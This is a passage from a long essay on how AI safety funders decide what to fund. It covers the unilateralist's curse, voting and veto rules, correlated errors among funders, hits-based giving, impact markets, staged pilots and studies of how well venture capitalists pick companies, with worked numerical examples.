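It is hard to know who should vote. Someone who thinks a whole type of project is harmful has little reason to start a fund for it, so a vote among its funders would leave out many of the people most likely to object. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms but don't resolve it. An AI safety funder considering a public campaign might therefore want opinions from people who work in government, including some who don't fund anything.

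Letting one funder decide removes the group's bias towards action, no matter how that funder is chosen. Bostrom and colleagues use the deliberately silly rule that the tallest person decides. One decider makes more mistakes than a vote because the other funders' knowledge goes unused. A more sensible version is to defer to an existing institution or build one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

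Funders can set a higher bar without communicating, each paying for a project only if it estimates the project's value to be well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best bar when the projects' true values average zero and vary as much as the errors in the estimates. It is 0.54 for two funders and 1 for four, and the same calculation gives about 1.13 for five.

The optimizer's curse helps explain the bar of 0.54. When errors are as widely spread as true values, a funder should halve its estimate, so a raw estimate of 0.54 becomes 0.27. The funder's decision matters only if the other funder's estimate is below the bar, so it should assume that is the case, which lowers the expected value from 0.27 to zero. The bar for a real pool would depend on the pool's average and spread, but a funder should set a higher bar for a project if many others could also pay for it.

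### What it means that nobody else has paid

A funder who likes an unfunded project should ask why it is still unfunded. In the example pool, a project that one evaluator accepts is worth 3.3 units on average if the funder knows nothing about other funders' decisions. If the funder learns that one equally good evaluator has refused the project, its expected value falls to almost zero. After two refusals it is −1.2, and after nine, −1.7.

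Usually the funder knows only that nobody else has funded the project, perhaps because nobody else has examined it. Suppose there are nine other funders, each with the same chance of having already examined the project. If that chance is 10%, the project is still worth about 1.7 units and the funder should go ahead. If it is above roughly 24%, the lack of funding is strong enough evidence against the project that the funder should refuse. A funder should therefore be more cautious about a proposal that has circulated for a year without funding than about a new one that looks equally good.

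But this reasoning doesn't remove all error, because the other funders can reason the same way. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies the problem in juries that must be unanimous to convict, where one juror can block a conviction much as one funder can launch a project. It shows that when jurors vote strategically, the unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely.

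Their model also applies to funders. Suppose there are fifteen funders, half of all projects are good and half do as much harm as the good ones do good, and each funder judges correctly 75% of the time. If they all follow their own judgment, 99% of the harmful projects will get funded. A cleverer funder notices that its approval matters only if the other fourteen have refused. In that case the project is almost certainly harmful, so the funder refuses too. But if every funder reasons this way, nothing gets funded. The others' refusals then reveal nothing about the project, so a funder who likes it should fund it after all.

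The funders reach an equilibrium when each pays for about 15% of the projects it likes, chosen at random. At least one funder then funds 43% of the harmful projects, and nobody funds 18% of the good ones. The average error rate is about 30%. This is much better than if each funder followed its own judgment, but worse than the 25% they would get by leaving every decision to one funder. Adding more funders hardly changes this. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

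Real funders don't pick at random among projects they like, and few reason this far, but the model shows how much they lose by guessing at one another's opinions instead of asking. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) considers juries that can communicate or end in a mistrial. Under fairly general conditions, jurors then have no reason to vote against their own judgment, and unanimity performs better than any other rule. The natural equivalent for funders is to compare opinions before anyone commits money.

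### When one approval should be enough

A project could go ahead if any one funder accepts it, or only if all of them do. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares these two rules as part of a larger comparison of economic systems. It calls an organisation a "polyarchy" if either of two people may accept a project, and a "hierarchy" if both must accept it. A single fund faces the same choice. It can pay for a project if one evaluator backs it (a champion rule), or only if all or most of them do (a consensus rule).

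Let *p*₁ be the chance that an evaluator accepts a good project and *p*₂ the chance that the evaluator accepts a harmful one. Sah and Stiglitz showed that one approval is the better requirement when

(total value of the good projects) × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) > (total harm of the harmful projects) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)

Both rules fund the projects that both evaluators like and reject those that neither likes, so they differ only on projects where the evaluators disagree. The chance of disagreement is 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) for a good project and 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) for a harmful one. The condition therefore depends on whether the disputed projects, taken together, are worth funding.

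In the example pool, the left side is 200 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 and the right side is 150 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 31.5, so the two rules are almost equally good. The evaluators would disagree about 41 of the 100 projects, and those 41 are worth a total of 1 unit. If each harmful project did more than about 5.1 units of harm, requiring both approvals would be better.

| Who must accept the project | Total value if each harmful project does no harm | 5 units of harm | 10 units of harm |
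|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fund everything) | 200 | 50 | −100 |
| The only evaluator | 160 | 115 | 70 |
| Either of two | 192 | 115.5 | 39 |
| Both of two | 128 | 114.5 | 101 |
| Any one of ten | 200 | 54 | −92 |
| Six of ten | 193 | 186 | 179 |
| All ten | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The best rule depends heavily on how much harm bad projects do. Consider a champion rule with ten evaluators, under which one approval is enough to fund a project. If bad projects are merely useless, this rule finds every good project and loses nothing by funding the useless ones too. If each bad project does 10 units of harm, the rule does far more harm than good. Requiring all ten approvals is safe but loses nine tenths of the good.

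Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees that require some number of approvals between one and all. The worse the pool of projects, the more approvals the committee should require. A simple majority is best if the average project is worth nothing and evaluators are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one.

A fund can choose how many approvals to require without knowing exactly how harmful the bad projects are. With ten evaluators in the example pool, requiring six approvals is best if each harmful project does between about 1.7 and 16 units of harm. Above 16, requiring seven is better. But this depends on the evaluators making independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they talk to each other every day.

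Committees also take a lot of work. Ten evaluators reviewing 100 projects carry out 1,000 reviews. It takes less work to have two people review each project and call in a third only when they disagree. This requires about 241 reviews and does 147 units of good. That is about 32 units more than with one evaluator, for 141 extra reviews. Each extra review therefore adds about 0.23 units, much less than the 0.65 that each of the original reviews added. A fund short of evaluators might reasonably save second opinions for projects that could do serious harm. Sah and Stiglitz add that delay can also be a disadvantage when people review a project one after another, so a committee whose members review it at the same time may be worth the additional work.

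Several funders can also remain independent while each requires consensus among its own evaluators. Two funders that each require approval from both of their two evaluators would do 148 units of good in the example pool, compared with 115.5 if each relied on one evaluator. Ten funders that each require three approvals would do 164 units, compared with 54. The extra approvals have the same effect as the higher bar in the bell-curve model, without the funders having to communicate. However, the ten funders would need thirty evaluators with independent opinions, about as many as the entire field had by the lower estimate from late 2025.

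### Grants of different sizes

Some people doubt that the curse applies to grants. One person can release rabbits, but several donors can share the cost of a project, and each chooses how much to give. Some may give too much and others too little.

This is right for some projects. Suppose ten funders each cover a tenth of a project's budget if they like it, and the project's effect is proportional to the money it gets. The total value for the example pool is then 115 units, the same as with one evaluator, so there is no curse. But if a tenth of the budget is enough to launch the whole project, the total is 54 again. If the project needs three of the ten funders before it can start, the total is 107, and if the project needs six, the total is 186.

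A project's minimum cost thus acts somewhat like a voting rule. Expensive projects need many supporters, unless one funder is very rich, while cheap ones can start with just one. A Speculator with $400,000 could pay for eight $50,000 advocacy campaigns without anyone else's agreement. Later funders might treat the first grant as a sign of quality, so even a small grant that achieves little by itself may matter.

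### Funders who make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume independent errors, but AI safety funders share donors, staff and ideas. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants and Lightcone Commons. The head of the Transformative AI Fund, which has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, also evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons. The person who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

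The curse is weaker when funders' errors are correlated. The chance that at least one of ten funders will fund a project worth −1 is 82% if their errors are independent, about 54% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 16% if all ten make exactly the same error, which is the same as for one funder.

Shared errors weaken the remedies more. If ten funders average their estimates and their errors are independent, the chance that they fund the project is less than 0.1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 9%. Discussion can't correct a mistake that they all make. A funder who wants a useful second opinion should therefore look for someone competent who learned about AI somewhere else, and worry less about how many people agree.

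### One big funder or several

The curse is an argument for having fewer funders make decisions, and decisions are already fairly concentrated in Coefficient Giving. Manifund's 2026 estimates for the thirteen funders add up to about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving, although the list counts some money twice. The next largest funder, the OpenAI Foundation, expects to give about a quarter as much as Coefficient Giving.

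Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues instead for spreading money across more funders. A single programme officer at a dominant funder can virtually decide whether an organisation survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. The whole field comes to share such a funder's blind spots, and a scandal or a loss of money there would damage the whole field. One funder is also unlikely to be good at judging both a $100,000 grant to a newcomer and a $100 million grant to an established group. Lewars points out that he would benefit if donors spread their money, because he runs an advisory firm for donors and has a small fund of his own.

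The example pool gives some support to his concern about blind spots. A lone evaluator refuses two good projects, which go unfunded if nobody else can fund them. A second independent funder recovers most of the loss, but at 5 units of harm per harmful project it adds nearly as much harm as good. *We need unhobbled donors*, by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, similarly urges individual donors to give quickly and support neglected projects that the "megafunders" won't. This advice is sound if the big funders haven't funded a project because they are slow or have rules against it, but dangerous if they looked at it and expected harm.

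Lewars takes the unilateralist's curse seriously, especially for AI safety, and has two replies. One is that there would be fewer than fifteen large funders, not hundreds. This isn't very reassuring, because most of the damage happens well before the number of funders reaches fifteen. In the example pool, going from two funders to fifteen lowers the total from 115.5 to 51, and adding hundreds more could lower it only to 50.

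His other reply is much better. He argues that a handful of funders who compare notes are barely unilateralists, while a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. The calculations support him on comparing notes, since even a majority vote does far better than a single decider. He admits that new foundations might hire from the same small group of people with the same views, which would make comparing notes less useful. He also expects new foundations to make worse grants at first and to compete with existing funders for experienced staff.

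Coefficient Giving sees large benefits in having diverse funders, and says it typically advises other donors on their independent giving rather than creating central pooled funds. Many of its grantees want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. The other donors' money makes grantees less dependent on one source, but if those donors follow Coefficient Giving's advice on what to fund, their giving does little to correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes.

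The number of foundations is a poor measure of how centralised the field is. Ten donors who follow one adviser are in effect a single decision-maker, and ten evaluators inside one large foundation could be more independent if they recorded their opinions separately. In these models, the best way to prevent harm without losing good projects is for many people to judge each project independently and then decide together, and whose money they spend matters less.

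### Vetoes

If funders respond to the curse by giving each of them a veto, they create the opposite problem, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. The most pessimistic funder then decides, so good projects are blocked more often as the number of funders grows. In the bell-curve model, a project truly worth +1 has a 42% chance of going ahead with five funders and an 18% chance with ten.

A veto can still be right for rare projects that might do enormous damage, because avoiding that damage matters more than losing some good projects. But it is a bad general rule, and it doesn't stop funders who haven't agreed to it. Those who ignore it may be the least cautious.

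The Survival and Flourishing Fund faced this question in 2026. The company that manages its grants set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give opinions on proposals when people were debating whether they would do more good than harm. Manifund reports that the panel was asked about 30 to 35 of these proposals. Early messages to the fund's evaluators said that the panel could approve or veto grants. According to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, this was a mistake, and the chief executive took responsibility for it. The panel's opinions are not binding, and the company typically tells the evaluators how many were positive and how many were negative.

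Sharing the count is close to the best approach in theory, since an enthusiast learns that others disagree, but no single dissenter gets to decide. But the chief executive wrote that the process led to confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company did not make some grants the evaluators had recommended. The company made the final decision about which grants to object to, so it could refuse a grant even though the panel could not.

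### Mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues concede that historical examples seem to favor acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that a principle of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress, because people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things.

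Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Schindler and Tubman defied people who wanted to kill or enslave others, not well-meaning colleagues who judged the common good differently. Successful mavericks are also easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. Semmelweis is a better example, because other doctors presumably wanted their patients to live. Bostrom and colleagues also answer that the curse could have done more good than harm in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, and that people who are no longer so deferential would need to guard against it.

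The harm a failure would do also matters. If a doctor tries washing his hands and it doesn't help, he has lost only a little time. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) makes a similar point about drug research and business. A chemist should usually send a promising molecule on to further testing despite signs of side effects, because later tests exist to catch them. An entrepreneur can try something most people think worthless, since society gains when many people try, even if most fail. Both cases resemble the table's column for bad projects that do no harm, where a champion rule does best.

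Armstrong thinks that the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions. Regulation has grown since 2016, but no one tests AI safety grants for side effects the way regulators test drugs. Many of these grants still resemble the chemist's molecule. If a researcher spends six months on an idea that doesn't work, other people can read the results and ignore them, so one enthusiastic funder is enough to justify the grant. A campaign that could turn a government against AI regulation is more like the rabbits, and its funder should first find out which other funders have considered it and what they decided.

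Requiring agreement can also make people afraid to disagree, and a vote is useful only if the voters have thought for themselves. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggested a way around this: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Funders could apply this by having each evaluator write down a score and reasons before seeing anyone else's.

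## Theory: betting on rare successes when failures can do harm

Coefficient Giving practises hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few great successes make up for the rest. It doesn't wait for its staff to agree before it makes a grant. The ideal hits-based grant goes to an unusual project that one well-informed person loves and most people doubt. The risk of this approach depends on how much harm the failures do, though the calculations about lone enthusiasts make it sound reckless.

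### Why most grants may fail

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky argued that a funder who wants to do the most good has no reason to prefer a certain success to a larger but unlikely one with the same expected value. For example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky was therefore willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and suspected that much of the best philanthropy does fail.

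His main evidence is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on long-term legal projects whose success they could not predict, and changed the American legal profession. A funder with one of these successes and many failures would still have a remarkable record.

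We hear more about successes than failures, but Karnofsky replies that these donors were already among the most prominent in their fields, so there can't be a huge number of forgotten ones like them. A more serious limit is that he chose the examples for the size of their effects, not for whether the effects were good. Someone who dislikes what conservative lawyers have achieved would call that "hit" a disaster. No one knows how often hits-based giving produces a hit, either. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* suggests comparing old foundations with more cautious government programmes, because the results of current grants could take decades to appear and the value of reducing existential risk may never be known.

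Consensus is a poor guide to projects like these. An idea with strong evidence and wide expert support probably has funding already, so a funder who insists on both will usually be late. Compromise also tends to remove whatever made a proposal unusual. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the argument, suggests that if committees of experienced professionals launched every startup, there would be many solid businesses and few breakthroughs.

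Karnofsky wanted the person who knew most about a cause to make most of the decisions about it, after hearing from others. Under a champion rule, by contrast, any one of several evaluators can approve a project, so a harmful project with ten evaluators has ten chances of approval instead of the one it would have with a single decision-maker.

Karnofsky knew that this approach could become an excuse for careless giving. A funder who follows it will sometimes disagree with most experts, fund friends of its staff, and make grants it can't fully justify in writing. He accepted this but wanted staff to disclose their connections, look for the best counterarguments, and admit their doubts. He also wanted them to ask why other funders hadn't supported a project, and to follow ordinary ethics however excited they were. They should imagine the best and worst plausible cases for each project, and the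 worse the worst case is, the harder they should look for counterarguments before going ahead.

The current version is somewhat stricter. Coefficient Giving wants grantees to have clear goals, looks for people with strong records, and has its staff forecast each grant's chance of success and check the forecasts later. It aims for projects whose worst case is acceptable. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants even when a risky one has a higher estimated value. The optimizer's curse is another reason to favour safer grants, since speculative projects usually have the least reliable estimates.

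Coefficient Giving counts among its hits its early support for David Baker's work on designing proteins with AI, which helped earn Baker a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also counts campaigns that persuaded over 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. Its disappointments include malaria research that hasn't yet saved lives, pandemic legislation that mostly never got its funding, and scientific projects that stalled. In the example pool, all of these would be among the sixty projects worth nothing. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that a badly run campaign could set back a policy goal, but it doesn't list one that did. If failures only waste money, the case for hits-based giving is very strong.

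### Where the comparison with venture capital fails

Both versions of the argument compare philanthropy with venture capital, where a few companies also make most of the profit. *High risk high reward philanthropy* reports that the best funds, those that returned more than five times what they invested, made 90% of their returns from about 20% of their deals. It also reports that 40% of venture capital deals return less than the investor put in.

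An investor who puts $1 million into a company that fails loses no more than that $1 million, even if the company's product injured thousands of people, because shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's debts. A philanthropist who wants to do good has to count the injuries as part of the loss.

This changes the value of a wide spread of results. In the example pool, an investor who owned the good results and could ignore the harm would count the thirty harmful projects as zero, and so value the average project at 2.0 units instead of 0.5. Now suppose the good and harmful projects are both more extreme, but the average with harm counted stays at 0.5.

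| | Example pool | More extreme pool |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each good project | +20 | +40 |
| Value of each harmful project | −5 | −11.7 |
| Average if losses stop at zero | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| True average if a funder pays for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True average per project considered, with vetting | 1.15 | 2.15 |

The more extreme pool is worth twice as much to the investor. A philanthropist who funds everything gains nothing from the wider spread, because the additional harm cancels the additional good. For a philanthropist who uses the evaluator from the earlier calculations, the more extreme pool is worth nearly twice as much. A philanthropist should therefore welcome a wide spread only if someone can spot the bad projects in advance or stop them in time.

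Making many grants is standard advice for anyone betting on rare successes, because it makes a success more likely. If a funder picks ten projects at random from a large pool with the example's proportions, the chance of at least one great success is 65%, but the chance of at least one harmful project is 97%. More grants also bring the funder's average result closer to the pool's average, which is useful only if that average is good.

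In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that people who believe in enormous successes should usually believe in enormous failures too. If a few projects do vastly more good than the rest, the distribution of results has a heavy right tail. They think most arguments for that tail also support a heavy left tail, in which a few projects do vastly more harm than ordinary bad ones. They conclude that a class of projects can do net harm even if almost every project in it does good.

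For example, suppose that only one of the thirty harmful projects in the pool actually did harm, and that it did 250 units. The pool would then be worth 200 − 250 = −50. A funder who made ten grants at random would have a 90% chance of avoiding the harmful one, and would probably conclude that the strategy was working. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a funder's approach is safe.

They argue that someone who fails at an important goal may crowd out a more competent person who would have succeeded, and that the harm is then as large as the success would have been. They allow that crowding out may be less likely than success. If a project has a 10% chance of achieving something worth 100 units and a 4% chance of preventing someone else from achieving it, the project is still worth 6 units in expectation.

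Another argument is that a project's effect is the product of many factors, such as how many people it reaches and how much it changes what they do. Multiplying many uncertain numbers tends to produce a few enormous results. This is less convincing as an argument about harm, because the product can be negative only if at least one factor is negative. That is a real possibility in AI governance, as Muehlhauser's doubts about regulation show.

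If disasters are that large, preventing one can be a great success. In the altered pool, a grant that prevented the 250-unit disaster would do as much good as twelve of the best projects. Kokotajlo and Oprea therefore see research into what could go wrong as one of the better things an altruist could fund.

### Impact markets

An impact market is an attempt to get investors to do a funder's vetting. The founder of a charitable project sells shares in it, called impact certificates, to investors who hope to profit. If the project succeeds, a foundation buys the certificates for roughly what the success was worth. The foundation only has to judge whether a project has worked, which is usually easier than predicting its success.

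Scott Alexander explains the possible saving in Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets*. Suppose many malaria projects cost $1 million each. A quarter will produce $5 million in benefits, and the rest will produce nothing. A foundation that can't tell them apart must spend $4 million per success. An investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million. If the foundation buys each success from the investor for between $2 million and $4 million, both are better off.

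This becomes a problem when a project can do harm. Another of Alexander's examples is a $1 million project that would cure malaria in Senegal, a benefit worth $5 million, but has a 25% chance of giving people cancer, at a cost of $100 million. Its expected value is 5 − 0.25 × 100 = −$20 million, so no sensible foundation would fund it in advance. But an investor who cares only about money has a 75% chance of selling a success for $5 million, an expected return of $3.75 million on a $1 million investment. If the project does harm, the certificates are worthless, but the investor loses only the $1 million.

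Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, made this the main objection to such markets. Investors would pay for a project everybody expected to do harm, as long as it had a reasonable chance of turning out well. In the example pool, a certificate for a random project would be worth 2 units to an investor whether each harmful project did 5 units of harm or 50.

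Betting against the harmful projects wouldn't help. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of success, and its certificates will sell for $1 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. They are worth $100,000 today, however much harm the project would do if it failed. Anyone who sold them short for less because the project is bad for the world would expect to lose money.

The objection is especially strong for AI. Much AI progress consists of published knowledge and shared software, which anyone can use and nobody can easily charge for. Impact markets exist to reward public goods like these. A commenter on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* who has designed mechanisms for impact markets expects current designs to make the alignment problem worse on balance, because they would pay people to speed up AI.

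### Attempts to charge investors for harm

The simplest fix is for foundations not to pay for luck. They would pay either the value of the result or their estimate of what the project was worth before anyone knew the result, whichever is lower. The Senegal project would then earn nothing even if it cured malaria. But foundations would have to estimate the project's risks, which removes part of the saving, and they would do so after seeing it succeed, when the risks are easy to underestimate.

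Every buyer would also have to follow the rule. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt point out that a certificate's price depends on the most generous future buyer, so careful foundations can't do much to offset a careless one. In the Senegal example, investors would break even with only a 27% chance that one careless buyer would pay the full $5 million after a success. This is the unilateralist's curse again, made worse because buyers can wait to see which risky projects happened to succeed.

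Commenters on their post suggested collateral, which investors would deposit at the start and lose if the project did harm. In the Senegal example, a deposit of $11 million would remove the expected profit, since the investors would have a 25% chance of losing it. The same deposit would hardly deter a similar project with a 1% chance of the same harm, apart from the cost of tying up the money. But choosing the size of the deposit again requires someone to estimate the harm before the project starts. A rival market could also attract investors by asking for no deposit, though it would need foundations willing to buy there.

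Insurance would leave that estimate to people with money at stake. A project's founders would have to buy a policy that paid the full cost of any harm, as judged later by a trusted panel. A fair premium for the Senegal project would be $25 million, so nobody would start it. Insurance is the most promising fix for moderate harms, but it requires founders to buy a policy at the outset, when few of them are thinking about selling certificates. It also works badly for rare catastrophes. A large enough disaster might leave nobody to pay the claim or receive the money, and an insurer who charged too little could profit for many years before anyone found out.

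A market could also refuse to list dangerous projects. Its managers would then be doing the vetting that the investors were supposed to do, although screening for danger is probably easier than predicting success.

The team building one such market replied to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt that they had spent most of nine months studying the risks, and that giving up because of those risks would be like abandoning self-driving cars because someone could tamper with street signs. As the team also noted, anyone can already offer a prize for something dangerous, but a permanent market would make it much easier for investors to profit from such prizes.

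So far, impact markets have been too small to do much good or harm. Manifund sent $45,000 to projects through certificates in 2023, compared with about $2 million in ordinary grants. The mechanics of its first certificate round worked, but the projects didn't seem quite as good as those in an earlier round of ordinary grants, possibly because there was less money. After three more programmes ended in early 2024, Manifund reported that it was hard to interest investors and that it had not found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions.

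Manifund's *What happened to impact markets* concludes that impact markets aren't worth the complication on a small scale, though its author still considers them the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. For now, the author suggests that founders start companies, so that small funders can buy shares and large funders can pay for good work. This avoids inventing a new financial instrument, but a company's shareholders also lose at most their stake, so Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's objection still applies.

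Some funders may judge projects as investors would, even without a market. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* values an early grant to Timaeus as if it had bought shares. It credits Timaeus, which raised about $600,000 in 2023, with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, a return of 53 times. By this measure, the $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors would now be worth $7.6 million. The calculation may show that the regrantors spotted good people early, but it measures money raised rather than good done, so the early investment in Anthropic would score very well whether or not it made AI safer.

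### Starting with a pilot

Venture capitalists can lose no more than their stake, and they also protect themselves by investing in stages and stopping when a company disappoints. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that it is nearly impossible to know what a new venture could become without a series of investments that test it. A philanthropist can copy this more safely than an impact market, because stopping a bad project can prevent harm as well as save money.

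Suppose a funder pays for a pilot of every project in the example pool. Each pilot produces a tenth of its project's total effect, good or bad, and then reveals which kind of project it is. The pilots are worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 units per project. The funder then continues only the ten good projects, which adds 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. The total is 1.85 units per project, compared with 0.5 for funding everything at once and 1.15 for vetting without pilots.

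But if all the harm happens during the pilot, the funder has done 150 units of harm before learning anything. Continuing the good projects still brings their total to 200, so the net result is 50 units, or 0.5 per project, the same as without a pilot.

| Share of the harm that happens during the pilot | Pilot every project | Vet first, then pilot those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.85 | 1.56 |
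| 38% | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.15 |

When the harm comes slowly, a funder with plenty of money does best to pilot every project, since vetting first would lose two of the ten good ones. When more than about 38% of the harm happens during the pilot, vetting first is better. Staging therefore protects against harm that is slow or reversible, but not against harm that happens at once. A researcher can't withdraw a dangerous finding after publishing it, and an advocacy group may make enemies in the first week of a campaign.

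The pilot also helps only if it distinguishes good projects from bad ones better than the evaluator does. If it is no better, the total is about 1.09 units, slightly less than vetting alone, because the funder accepts some harm to learn what the evaluator could have told it without any. Leopold Aschenbrenner once gave $200,000 through Manifund for alignment research on language models, then another $200,000 two months later after seeing the progress. Two months is long enough to learn whether researchers are productive, but probably too short to learn whether a company will use their results to build stronger models sooner.

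In *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (2019), a firm runs a small pilot before making an investment it can't undo. As results arrive, it revises the probability that the project is good. The best policy is to expand once the probability reaches an upper threshold, abandon the project once it falls to a lower one, and otherwise continue the pilot. A grantmaker could similarly write down beforehand which results would lead to more money and which would end the grant. However, the model doesn't account for harm that continuing the pilot might do to others.

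*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, draws on earlier research to list three conditions for a sequence of decisions to work like a financial option. The decision-maker must have a credible right to go further, limited losses, and a meaningful choice to make later. An AI safety funder may not meet the last two, because losses can spread far beyond the grant, and once a pilot has attracted attention, other funders may continue the project whatever the first one decides.

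Staging can also change what people choose to fund. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that when early tests became cheaper, some investors gave a little money and limited oversight to more startups, and abandoned more of them. Innovation shifted towards ideas that investors could test quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies. AI safety funders who relied on pilots might similarly favour six-month experiments over work on institutions, because they would learn little from six months of that work.

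### What caution costs

Coefficient Giving observes that nearly all ambitious grants have some chance of a bad outcome. A funder that refused any project that might do harm would avoid most of these problems, but it would also refuse most of the best ambitious grants. Karnofsky notes that all of his historical hits involved some controversy, and the research McCormick funded might never have found another funder willing to take the risk.

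Suppose a safe project would certainly do 1 unit of good. An ambitious one has a 20% chance of doing 20 units of good, a 10% chance of doing 10 units of harm, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 4 − 1 = 3 units, so a funder who rejects any project that could do harm gives up two thirds of that value. If the possible harm were 40 units, the ambitious project would be worth 4 − 4 = 0, and a funder who counts the harm correctly should choose the safe one, even with no dislike of risk.

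A risk-averse funder gives losses more weight than equal gains. If the funder counts each unit of harm as two, the original ambitious project is worth 4 − 2 = 2 units, which is still better than the safe project. The decision would change only if the weight were more than three. People have good reason to be averse to risk with their own money, because a second million dollars improves a person's life less than the first. It is much harder to argue that the 5,000th life a grant saves matters less than the first.

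Many of the usual reasons for caution are reasons to correct the estimate of a project's value. If forecasts for ambitious projects are too optimistic, the funder should lower them. If a catastrophe would be permanent, the funder should count everything it would destroy. After these corrections, the funder shouldn't add a further safety margin for the same reasons. A funder may still give harm extra weight because they believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. That is a respectable moral position, but the funder should state it and choose the weight openly, because the weight can't be checked against evidence as a forecast can.

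Refusing a grant isn't safe either if the world is already in danger. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a project has a 60% chance of lowering it to 9.9% and a 40% chance of raising it to 10.1%. Funding the project lowers the overall chance to 9.98%. A funder who refuses because of the 40% avoids blame for making things worse, but leaves the risk at 10%. If the project were more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, the same reasoning would support refusing, so great danger alone doesn't justify funding a project.

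Coefficient Giving aims to fund projects whose worst case is acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out much of AI safety, because almost any project in the field could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. It makes more sense to compare the worst plausible case of funding a project with the worst plausible case of refusing it. For example, if a funder pays outsiders to test whether a new model can help someone make a weapon, their findings might leak. If the funder refuses, the model's developer might release a dangerous model that no outsider has tested.

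## Observational studies: can evaluators tell good projects from bad?

Comparing the worst case of funding a project with the worst case of refusing it helps only if the evaluator can foresee either. In the formula for the value of vetting, this foresight is *r*, the correlation between an evaluator's judgments and the projects' true values. Most of the worked examples used 0.6. Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety grants, but studies of how well venture capitalists pick companies and how well scientists pick research projects have found correlations well below 0.6.

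### A venture capital firm and the companies it refused

*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) studies a small Chicago firm that tries to see every new company seeking early venture capital in the American Midwest. From 2015 to 2021 the firm considered 8,815 companies, analysed 366 in depth and invested in 114. It scored the 366 on their team, market and product, and on their prospects for later funding or a sale. Jang and Kaplan then checked how the companies, including those the firm had refused, had fared by March 2024. The table leaves out companies that the firm refused because of their location.

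| What the firm did | Companies | Later raised at least $10 million | Later raised at least $25 million | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invested | 114 | 32% | 13% | 26% |
| Scored, then refused | 244 | 15% | 5% | 32% |
| Refused without scoring | 5,041 | 7% | 3% | 56% |

The firm had some ability to pick successful companies. Among the companies it scored, it invested in about half of those that later raised $10 million and about 27% of the rest. (The evaluator in the example pool accepts 80% of the good projects and 30% of the others.) If the firm's judgments and the companies' results both follow bell curves, the firm's rates correspond to an *r* of about 0.34.

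At the final choice, the firm was better at finding big successes than at avoiding failures. The gap between failure rates of 26% and 32% could be luck. About 350 companies that the firm never scored went on to raise $10 million, nearly ten times as many as it had funded. Passing them over was not always a mistake, since a small firm can't invest in every good company, and it refused some only because they were already too expensive.

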